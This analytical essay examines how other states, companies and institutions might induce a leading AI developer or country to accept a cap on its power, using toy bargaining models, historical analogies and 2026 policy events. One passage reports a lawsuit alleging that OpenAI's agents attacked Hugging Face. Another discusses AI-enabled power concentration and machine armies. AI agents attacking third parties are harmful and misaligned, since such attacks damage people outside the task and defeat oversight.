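The two governments have agreed on much less than the companies have proposed. After a summit in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

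According to Berkowitz, the dialogue's next meeting was due by November. Regular meetings could let the two governments start with small promises and move on to larger ones once each had seen the other keep its word.

An incident channel is a sensible first step because it requires almost nothing of either country, and each can see whether the other uses it. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits how much AI-enabled power either country may hold, or commits either to give anything up if the other does the same.

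## What others can pay or withhold

A leader that sees no reason of its own to accept a cap might still accept one if others offer or withhold enough. Other countries and companies control chips, energy, markets and money that the leader needs, and they can offer these in return for restraint or withhold them until it agrees. The leader can bargain too, by sharing its gains with anyone who might otherwise try to stop it.

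### What each lever is worth

In Forethought's model, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1. For a leader with a 90% chance of winning, the table shows how each action by others, taken alone, changes the smallest share the leader would accept. The size of each effect is hypothetical.

| What others do | Assumed effect | Smallest share accepted, logarithmic utility | Smallest share accepted, linear utility |
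|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 40% | 90% |
| Cut off chips and chip-making equipment if it refuses | Its chance of winning falls to 80% | 16% | 80% |
| Close their markets if it refuses | Winning is worth only 8,000 units | 33% | 72% |
| Supply extra energy if it signs | The total to divide grows to 12,500 units | 32% | 72% |
| Provide capital if it signs | It gets 500 units that don't count towards its cap | 35% | 85% |

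The chip embargo most affects a leader with logarithmic utility, because it doubles the chance of the outcome this leader most wants to avoid. A leader with linear utility cares as much about the size of the prize as about avoiding that outcome. Carrying out the embargo would be riskier than threatening it, because it would narrow the gap between the racers, and closely matched rivals tend to take more risks with safety.

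Security guarantees work differently, by making it less dangerous to sign. The table assumes that everyone keeps the deal. If the leader instead sees a 10% chance that its rival will break the cap, win, and leave the leader with 1 unit, signing is as dangerous as racing, and the leader would accept no less than 100%, whether its utility is logarithmic or linear. If guarantees from other powers cut that chance to 2%, its minimum would fall to 47% with logarithmic utility and 92% with linear utility. For a company, the nearest equivalent is a government's promise not to seize it.

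All of this works only if others make their help conditional on the leader accepting a cap. If allies sell the leader extra chips whether or not it accepts one, and its chance of winning rises to 95%, the minimum it will accept rises from 40% to 63%, assuming logarithmic utility. Suppliers who only want to do business can therefore make a cap harder to get.

### Paying rivals to accept the leader's position

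The leader may prefer to pay others rather than accept a cap on its power. In the earlier example of preventive attack, the rival attacked because it expected to lose 30 by waiting and only 20 by going to war. If the leader shared enough of its gains to reduce the rival's expected loss from waiting by 40%, to 18, the rival would stay at peace without any cap.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a case in which the leader might have to offer both money and restraint. An American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. The monitoring is mostly one-way because China has so little computing power. China might also receive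 the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains. Although it is the stronger side, the United States would accept inspectors and might pay because the alternative may be nuclear war. These benefits would also give China something to lose if the agreement collapsed.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies sign contracts committing them in advance to donate part of their profits if AI ever makes those profits extraordinarily large. The amount owed would depend on a company's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket.

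| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

These thresholds are very high. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so the company would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company that had reached even the second bracket, the state-owned oil producer Saudi Aramco.

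In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

Such a promise is cheap for a company that will probably never have to pay. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching that level and would then owe the same amount every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the chance were 10% and the payments began in ten years, the expected cost would be about $200 billion, so they think companies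 need to sign early. They add that a company that refuses might lose the money anyway, because voters facing mass unemployment could demand that the government tax or seize it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies that compete to build powerful AI and can join a windfall clause, which commits the winner to give away some of its prize. In the model, companies gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous, probably because a winner that must give away some of its prize has less reason to cut corners for it. Companies also rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. This is encouraging because a company that discovers it is ahead has the most to gain by leaving.

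However, the clause shares money without limiting anyone's power. O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates so that a company always keeps more when it earns more. A company with profits equal to half of gross world product would donate 22% of gross world product and keep 28%. The clause also does little to make a leader readier to accept a cap. If the shares in Forethought's model are treated as profits, the 90% favourite's minimum falls only from 40% to 39%, because the clause takes a similar cut whether the leader wins everything or settles for less. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could donate stock instead of cash to protect its ability to raise money, but the stock would be non-voting, so the recipients would have no say in what the company did with its AI.

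The clause does have one advantage over a tax. Revenue from an American tax on an American company goes to Americans, while the clause could pay people anywhere, including in countries that might otherwise try to stop the company.

### Selling shares in the leader

Other countries could also buy shares in the leading developer. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while investors around the world, including foreign governments, own shares in them. Governments would set rules for responsible development, the companies would strengthen their internal governance, and countries could add further agreements where useful and feasible. The plan also calls for protection against expropriation, since foreigners' shares are worth little if the host government can seize the company.

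Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles. That is its main attraction for a leading company, which gets capital and gives up only what companies normally give shareholders, a share of the profits and some votes. Bostrom considers the model more inclusive, practical and compatible with everyone's incentives than proposals based on the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organisation Intelsat, especially if AGI comes soon.

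Foreign shareholders would have less to fear from the company's success, but they would have little power to restrain it, because the company's own government would still control it even if they held most of the votes. Wide ownership could also make a leader less interested in a cap, because its shares in a rival would already provide much of the insurance that made a cap attractive. Suppose the United States and China each own a tenth of whatever the other wins, so that the loser gets 1,000 units and the winner keeps 9,000. A leader with a 90% chance of winning and logarithmic utility would then want at least 72% of the total to accept a cap, compared with 40% without the shares.

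### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants a group of mostly democratic governments to build AGI together. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), he models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus some countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models themselves, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals. Members would stop training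 frontier models for AI research outside the project. Countries that stayed out but stopped such training would get cheap access to the project's AI and a promise that the project would not use it against their sovereignty. Countries that continued such training would lose all trade in AI-related products.

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what aims to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These rules limit American power, but the limit is fragile because only countries can vote. If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points for sale, the United States would hold two-thirds of the remaining votes by itself. The other founders' consent would then be the only check, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement. He also proposes physical safeguards,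 including data centres abroad and kill switches that all the founders could use, though he admits that the United States might refuse the switches.

MacAskill lists what the other countries could offer Washington in return:

- a share of the costs, when a single training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade
- skilled researchers who might not want to help build an AGI that only the United States controls
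- first place in the queue for advanced chips, and a refusal to supply countries that don't comply

They could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China instead, ban their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival system. MacAskill suggests they form a coalition before approaching Washington, so that it can't deal with them one at a time. He concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe someone else's AGI could leave them powerless. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little.

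That last point is also the plan's weakness as a cap. MacAskill acknowledges that it would let the United States entrench its dominance through a monopoly it largely controls. The smaller founders would gain some protection from the United States, but China, if it stayed out, would face a stronger leader.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose including the rival from the start. They think AI disarmament is hopeless, because both countries would have to give up new medicines, inventions and enormous wealth along with the weapons. Sharing is more feasible because a model can be copied at almost no cost, so a leader can bring its rival level immediately by sharing its best model. However, either country might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

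They propose that the two countries merge leading laboratories, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that is better than any other in the world. Both governments would put their AI investments into it. The laboratory would build one base model, and each country would get a version adapted to its politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run models, roughly equally. Otherwise one country could run 10,000 times as many copies of the model as the other.

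The equal split makes this proposal closer to a cap than the others. A leader with logarithmic utility would accept the split unless the leader was almost sure to win. But moving to an equal split would be painful. If the United States had 80% of the world's AI chips and China had the rest, the United States would have to hand over 30% of the world's chips or let China build until it had as many.

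A joint laboratory also probably would not solve the problem of secrecy. A country could take what its researchers learned there and train a better model at home. Putting most known resources into the laboratory would make this harder, but the two governments would still need a way to find hidden data centres.

### Using trade to get a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most obvious thing to throttle is China's access to advanced chips.

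The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay supports their premise. Amodei backed the chip controls and also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. That would have closed off two of the ways China gets round the controls.

Commentators disagree about whether to use trade pressure. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that only maximum pressure through export controls, combined with a narrow dialogue, can change Beijing's calculations. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept apart from the economic contest, because "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." Her approach makes sense for talks in which each side explains what it fears and how it manages the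 risks. A cap would be much harder to keep separate from trade, because it has to set how much computing power each side may have.

Pressure on a follower can also loosen the cap on the leader. If throttling would cut China's chance of winning from 10% to 5%, the smallest share China accepts in Forethought's model falls from 0.03% to 0.02%, which hardly matters. But the smallest share the leader accepts rises from 40% to 63%. If Goldstein and Salib are right, China would actually demand far more than the model implies. A threat would then work only if it came with an offer that let China catch up, such as more chips once it complied.

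Washington may be unable to make either the threat or the offer convincingly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power, and predicts something in between.

### Whether pressure works on a leader

The United States, the leading country in AI, has given way to pressure from China too. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Its export controls on them "spooked" the Trump administration into seeking a détente over technology, according to Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions,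 including those that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce.

But this pressure only persuaded the United States to restrict China less. Persuading it to restrict itself would be much harder, and American politicians do not seem to want a deal that does so. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported before the September summit that neither president appeared interested in a slowdown. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

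### Who has leverage now

The strongest leverage over the United States belongs mostly to its allies. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* credits "the United States and its allies" with decisive advantages in AI chips, and puts Chinese chips at least a generation behind. Those advantages depend on the allies. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory.

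If these suppliers acted together, they could severely slow American AI. But they would lose some of their best customers, and the United States could retaliate, because Taiwan relies on it for defence and the light sources in ASML's machines come from California. No supplier's government has yet made chip sales to the United States conditional on a limit to American power.

China's leverage also has limits. Commentators on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, discussed how China might enforce its rare-earth controls against TSMC. They thought a threat to bar TSMC's products from China would be empty, because it would hurt China more.

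The European Union can restrict access to its market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A 3% fine would not deter a company that expected to dominate the world economy. Losing the European market, roughly a sixth of world output, would seriously hurt a company that still needs customers. That loss would matter less to a government that wanted AI mainly for military reasons. The Act does not limit how powerful a developer may become, so the EU would need a new law to demand a cap.

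The US government has the most leverage over the American companies. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD got permission in August 2025 to resume selling advanced AI chips to China, on condition that 15% of the revenue went to the US Treasury, down from the 20% President Trump first asked for. The government could in principle use its power over export licences to secure restraint, but here it used that power to raise money.

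### How long leverage lasts

Threatening to cut off supplies encourages the target to make its own. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the American chip controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* adds that China has reduced its dependence on the American market, which makes tariff threats less effective.

A leader under similar pressure would probably do the same, with better AI to help it. In the first example, a chip embargo cut the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 80% and its minimum share from 40% to 16%. If the leader later made most of its own chips, so that an embargo cut its chance of winning only to 88%, its minimum share would be 33%.

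MacAskill expects other countries to make their most drastic threats once they believe an intelligence explosion is close, but by then a chip embargo might achieve little. If better software drove the explosion, the leader could continue with the chips it already had. Countries that want a cap should therefore use their leverage early and trade it for something the leader can't easily undo, because they may not be able to make the same threat again.

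Other countries should be careful about accepting money in place of power. A country that lives on payments from a dominant leader has to trust the leader to keep paying when nobody can make it. Payments in voting shares or computing power do transfer power, provided that the recipient controls them. If a leader with 70% of the world's computing power gave chips equal to 10% of the world total to a rival with the other 30%, the split would become 60–40. If the rival were China and the leader paid it the same value in dollars, export controls would limit how much computing power China could buy.

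## What a leader gains from being seen to accept limits

A leader needs other people's cooperation as well as chips and money. Engineers have to be willing to work for it, customers to rely on it, and allies to host its data centres or troops. People who accept its position as legitimate will do these things on ordinary terms. If they resent or fear it, the leader has to pay them more, watch them or force them. A leader can therefore gain more than it loses by limiting its power, if the limit makes others more willing to accept the power it keeps.

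### What consent is worth

Suppose a leader and its partners produce 100 units a year. If the leader pressed its advantage, it could take 80 but would use 30 to make the others comply, leaving it with 50. If it accepted limits, it would take only 60 but would need just 5 to secure compliance, leaving it with 55. In this hypothetical case, the leader is better off accepting limits because it saves 25 units on enforcement and gives up only 20.

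AI companies already suffer from a lack of trust. The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for the public's low opinion of AI, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). That opinion has fed opposition to data centres around the United States, and Baker worries that it is making business difficult. Amodei replied that the cause was "a crisis of trust", and that companies would have to deliver the benefits they had promised. A cap would probably help only a little, since much of the hostility seems to be about jobs and electricity bills.

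Foreign governments' fears have more to do with power. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn notes that Britain is now assessing what it would lose without access to the best American models. Britain has a £500 million fund for sovereign AI and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. American companies may lose sales to the resulting alternatives, and Washington may lose influence. A binding promise not to cut off allies would give them less reason to build their own AI, though it would limit how the United States uses its power rather than cap that power.

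### Strategic restraint

The political scientist John Ikenberry has the best-known theory of why a dominant state would limit itself. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) starts from the end of a great war, when the winner has a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate the other states, leave them to their disputes, or build institutions they are willing to join. To get them to join, it has to convince them that it will neither bully nor desert them.

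Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the United Nations, NATO and the security treaty with Japan. These gave its allies some influence over American policy and put some limits on what Washington could do to them. Ikenberry calls such an order "constitutional" because it reduces what a state can gain by being the most powerful. Weaker states can accept losing a dispute because the loss does not put them permanently at the winner's mercy. A binding cap on a leading AI developer or state has much the same purpose.

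In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry argues that a dominant state that accepts limits spends less on coercion, because other states follow rules they have agreed to. They are also more likely to see its position as legitimate. If the institutions behind those rules last, they continue to protect its interests after its power declines. Weaker states could wait for that decline to get better terms, but they have a reason to sign early, because they most need protection from the leader while it is strongest.

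Ikenberry expects the leader to bind others as tightly as it can while keeping its own freedom to act. He also concedes that long-lasting institutions appeal less to a leader that expects to stay dominant indefinitely. This is a serious problem for a cap on AI-enabled power, because a decisive strategic advantage is by definition one its holder can keep.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions can really constrain a dominant state. Glaser (2019) agrees with him. A state that breaks its commitments damages its reputation, but when the stakes are high enough, it gains far more than it loses, especially as governments tend to discount later costs. Weak states also most need the commitment to hold when the stakes are high.

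Schweller's examples include the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States refused to support Britain and France, and President Nixon's opening to China, on which he did not consult Japan. Glaser thinks the postwar handling of West Germany is a more telling case, because in these two examples the allies were not trying to protect themselves from the United States. After the Second World War, Britain and France wanted protection from a future West Germany. They could have tied it into a purely European institution, but they did not trust one to restrain a rearmed Germany and wanted American power in Europe instead.

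Ikenberry has since softened his claim. In the preface to *Liberal Leviathan*, he distinguishes a strong version from a weaker one. The strong version was that the United States had bound itself so thoroughly that it could not break free, and he admits that the George W. Bush administration tried to break free. The weaker version was that a president could try but would suffer for it, and he thinks Bush may well have, since the administration retreated from its policies in its last years. The penalty these institutions imposed might deter a leader in an ordinary dispute, but it would hardly deter one that could gain nearly everything by breaking its word.

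It is also hard to tell how much the institutions contributed. Glaser argues that Western Europeans accepted American troops because they needed help against the Soviet Union and already thought the United States had little interest in dominating them. The Soviet Union was outside NATO, so American self-restraint within the alliance did little to reassure it. China would be in the same position if the United States accepted limits that only its allies could enforce.

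### How limits helped the English Crown to borrow

English history has a clearer case of a ruler who became stronger by losing some freedom of action. Before 1688, English kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, which his lenders did not get back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

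In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Afterwards the Crown could no longer rewrite the terms of a loan, raise taxes or dismiss judges on its own authority. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that these limits made the Crown's promises believable. Wealthy people lent to the government, and through Parliament they could now block any default that hurt them.

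The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from under 3% of national output to about 40%. By 1720 it was £54 million. But the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 8% in 1698, 5% in 1721 and 3% in 1731. North and Weingast think England could not have beaten France in the wars of the period without the borrowed money.

Later historians have challenged both the figures and the explanation. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) summarises their case. English interest rates did not match the best on the continent until 1730, some forty years after the reforms that supposedly lowered them. In the early 1690s the English Crown paid 10% on short-term loans, while France paid 5% and Austria 5% to 6%, although neither had a parliament that could restrain its ruler. On this view, English rates fell mainly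 because England belatedly copied continental methods of managing debt.

Cox replies that interest rates are an incomplete measure of lenders' trust. Lenders who distrust a king mostly refuse to lend, or lend little and for short periods, because a higher rate gives him more reason to default. When Cox separates short-term from long-term loans, he also finds that rates fell fairly promptly. Short-term rates dropped from 10% in the early 1690s to between 7% and 9% from 1694 to 1700. But the amount of lending changed far more. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, then £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year from 1665 to 1685, then more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. These increases are good evidence that people became willing to trust the government with far more money, though war with France also greatly increased its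 need for funds.

Cox argues that the most important limit on William was his dependence on Parliament for short-term grants of money. At first, Parliament granted him the customs revenue for only six months at a time. Cox estimates that it could cut off about £2.2 million of the king's £2.9 million annual income within a year. Allowing for the delay, that threat was worth 69% of his income, compared with 7% for James II. So William had to keep returning to Parliament for money, and Parliament did not have to trust him for long.

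William accepted these limits only under pressure. He refused to let Parliament control new borrowing until 1693, when he was desperate for money to fight France and part of his customs revenue was about to lapse. North and Weingast also stress that the limits were forced on the Crown, often violently. The episode shows that a ruler can gain from limits, but gives little reason to expect a ruler to foresee the gain.

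The example of the Crown and its lenders also applies only partly to an AI company. A company's lenders, like the Crown's, get the same repayment however rich the borrower becomes, so they should welcome a cap that makes war or seizure less likely. Its shareholders may not, because a cap removes part of the gain they invested for. A leader that accepted a cap would probably find it easier to borrow and harder to sell shares.

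### Insurance against losing control of the leader

Even if a country is certain to win the AI race, its leaders may be much less certain of staying in office. This gives them a domestic reason to accept limits, because the same limits would bind whoever replaces them.

Ikenberry compares his argument to the theory that a ruling party creates strong courts when it expects to lose an election, because it wants judges who can protect it from the next government. He cites Tom Ginsburg's work on Asian courts and Jodi Finkel's on Argentina, Peru and Mexico. In 1994, Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which had been in power since 1929, gave the Supreme Court new authority to strike down laws, and in 2000 the party lost the presidency.

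Suppose the party in office gets 100 units and its opponent gets nothing when courts are weak, but the party in office gets 70 and its opponent 30 when courts are strong. If every unit is worth the same to the party, it should want strong courts once its chance of losing office is above 50%. If it values units at their square root, it should want them once that chance is above about 23%.

American governments should find this argument persuasive. The party in office lost the White House in each of the last three presidential elections, so a president who built an AI-enabled army or surveillance system might well see an opponent take control of it. A cap on the executive's share of AI-enabled power, upheld by Congress and the courts, would protect both parties.

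The same reasoning applies inside a company. A chief executive may trust their own judgement but not that of a co-founder, a successor or an official who takes over the company in an emergency. Limits on the chief executive's office would guard against the co-founder and the successor. Guarding against the official is harder, because a government that can seize a company can usually also change the rules the company operates under. The company would need limits that bind the government too.

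This kind of insurance works only if the limits survive the change of power. A new government can pack a court or ignore it. Leaders also lose this motive if they think AI will let them stay in power for good. And those who write the limits tend to serve their own interests. Ran Hirschl, another scholar whom Ikenberry cites, uses the term "hegemonic preservation" for departing elites' use of courts to lock in the policies they prefer. A leader that proposed a cap out of fear for its own future might similarly choose one that preserved its present advantages.

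### The AT&T decree of 1956

A dominant company may also accept limits to avoid something worse. In the mid-twentieth century, AT&T provided most of the telephone service in the United States, and its subsidiary Western Electric made most of the equipment. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the two. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept.

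AT&T agreed to stay out of nearly every business except regulated communications. It also had to license its existing patents, about 7,800, free to almost any American company. These included patents on the transistor, invented at its research arm, Bell Labs. In return it kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and its telephone monopoly. It avoided a break-up for 28 years, until the settlement of a later antitrust suit split it up in 1984.

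Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that inventions building on Bell's patents increased by 17% in the first five years after the patents became free. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. But there was no increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut out competitors by buying from its own subsidiary.

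The decree limited where AT&T could expand without weakening it where it was already dominant. A leading AI company would probably find this kind of limit easiest to accept. It might license its older models freely or promise not to make weapons, while keeping its newest models and computing power. AT&T's restrictions were still significant, because they kept one of the world's best electronics laboratories out of the commercial computer business just as that business was taking off.

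AT&T signed because a court might have imposed something worse. A leader that faces no such threat has less reason to settle.

### Pressure on AI companies in 2026

Two lawsuits filed in November might create a threat of this kind. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits cite the companies' own leaders on the dangers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI four days later, alleging that poor safeguards had made its agents' attack on Hugging Face foreseeable.

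The nonprofits are asking for a much more drastic remedy than the separation AT&T faced, and a court may be reluctant to grant it. California's complaint is narrower and looks more likely to end in a settlement. That settlement would presumably cover how OpenAI tests and contains its models, but a company with excellent safeguards can still become dominant.

In September, the state legislators who sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the leading companies to agree immediately on a way of pacing development that outsiders could verify. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, say that this would not replace legislation, but admit that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. That is an honest reason to ask the companies to move first, but it weakens the implied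 threat that legislators will act if they don't.

Employees can put pressure on a company quickly, because researchers who understand frontier models are scarce and many could find another job within days. The Center for AI Safety reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

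Resignations attract attention, but they also remove people who might have argued for limits inside the company. A credible threat by many employees to leave together would probably achieve more. Companies can also push back. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers on October 9 for what the company called a breach of trust. The researchers dispute that account and say they fear the company's handling of the matter has discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

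The federal government has taken the gentlest approach, a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

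This is a good bargain for the companies because they can cite outside scrutiny and the president's approval while giving up little they value. The audits could still matter later if investors or courts come to rely on them and a company that drops its auditor has to explain why.

The nonprofits want to stop frontier development altogether, while the other critics and officials are asking for it to be safer or slower. A company could meet those requests for safety or slowness and still end up with most of the world's AI-enabled power. Nobody with leverage over the companies has yet made their approval conditional on a cap.

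### When AI replaces workers, soldiers and customers

The case for seeking consent depends on the leader needing people who could refuse to cooperate, and AI may reduce that need. In the first example, the leader kept 50 units by pressing its advantage and 55 by accepting limits. If AI surveillance and automated policing cut the cost of enforcing compliance by 80% in both cases, the leader would keep 74 units without limits and 59 with them. Any fall of more than 20% in that cost would leave the leader better off without limits.

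Workers will probably be the first to lose their leverage over the leader. If AI can do a company's research, the company can ignore its researchers' threats to resign. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Customers and lenders matter as long as the leader needs their money to buy supplies. A government with automated mines, factories and power stations could supply itself, so it would not have to ask a parliament for funds every six months, as William did.

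Soldiers may matter most. North and Weingast point out that the English Crown nearly won its struggle with Parliament. They argue that if England had had a standing army, the Crown would have controlled it, and the country might have developed more like France or Spain. But even a standing army consists of people, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas an army of machines might obey any order from whoever controlled it.

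This change is unlikely to happen all at once. A leader whose AI does all its research may still depend for years on Taiwanese chip factories, foreign minerals and the electricians who build its data centres. During that time, winning others' consent is still worth some concessions. Some leaders will also want consent for its own sake, because they would rather be admired than feared. But a leader that expects to need nobody in ten years would be accepting a permanent limit in return for only ten years of benefits.

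The insurance motive could grow stronger as AI replaces people. A general who can refuse an order, or a minister whose department can delay carrying one out, has some protection against the head of government. Both lose that protection when AI does the work. So the officials, directors and officers around a leader have good reason to insist on limits while the leader still needs them, even if they don't care about outsiders.

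Limits that insiders agree on among themselves may not protect anyone else, though. They could divide power within the group without capping the group's total share. The English settlement protected lenders and landowners who had a voice in Parliament, but most English people had no such voice.

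## Why a leader's promise of future restraint is hard to believe

A leader may have good reasons to accept a cap today but none to keep it once dominant. Its rivals can foresee this, so they may turn down a deal that would leave both sides better off, even if the leader means to honor it.

### Bargaining while power shifts

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses it to explain why states sometimes fight wars that both would rather avoid. In his model, a rising state and a declining one repeatedly divide something valuable, such as territory. The rising state will demand a larger share once it is stronger. It could promise not to, but nobody could enforce that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance.

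Neither side in the model misunderstands the other, and both want to avoid the costs of war. Fearon stresses that the mistrust comes from their situation. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, not a later attack. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans as it grew stronger. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Even with the promise, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russia.

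A leading AI power might never attack anyone and still use its new strength to rewrite the terms of a cap. Inspections would not solve this, because inspectors can report how strong the leader is but not what it will demand later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for such deals to fail. They fail when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. In symbols, with side 1 gaining power,

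δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each side could secure by force from period t onwards, and B is the value of everything there is to divide. As before, δ is the weight an actor gives to the next period compared with this one. The right-hand side is the surplus from a peaceful deal.

Suppose a leader and a rival divide one unit a year, with δ at 0.9, so B is 10. A war would destroy a fifth of the total. Each side now has an even chance of winning, so each could secure 4 by fighting, and the surplus is 2. Next year the leader's chance will rise to 90%. It will then be able to secure 7.2 by force, and nobody will believe a promise to accept less. The most it can credibly offer the rival is all of this year's unit plus a share of later years worth 2.52 today. That offer is worth 3.52, less than the 4 the rival could get by fighting now.

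A deal is still possible if the leader's chance rises to no more than about 83%. It is also possible if the rise to 90% takes four years instead of one, because no single year's shift then comes close to the surplus. An intelligence explosion is therefore especially bad for trust, and slower development would make a leader's promises easier to believe.

The prospect of a very destructive war should make deals easier. If both sides care about the future as much as the present, Powell's condition for a deal to fail in this kind of model becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. When war would destroy half of everything, no shift is large enough to ruin the deal. This is somewhat reassuring for nuclear powers, but the formula assumes that a war next year would be as destructive as a war this year. A leader with a decisive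 strategic advantage might be able to fight with almost no destruction. In the example, if the leader's chance rose only to 80%, it could offer the rival 4.24 if war stayed as destructive as before. If war stopped being destructive, it could offer only 2.8, and the deal would fail.

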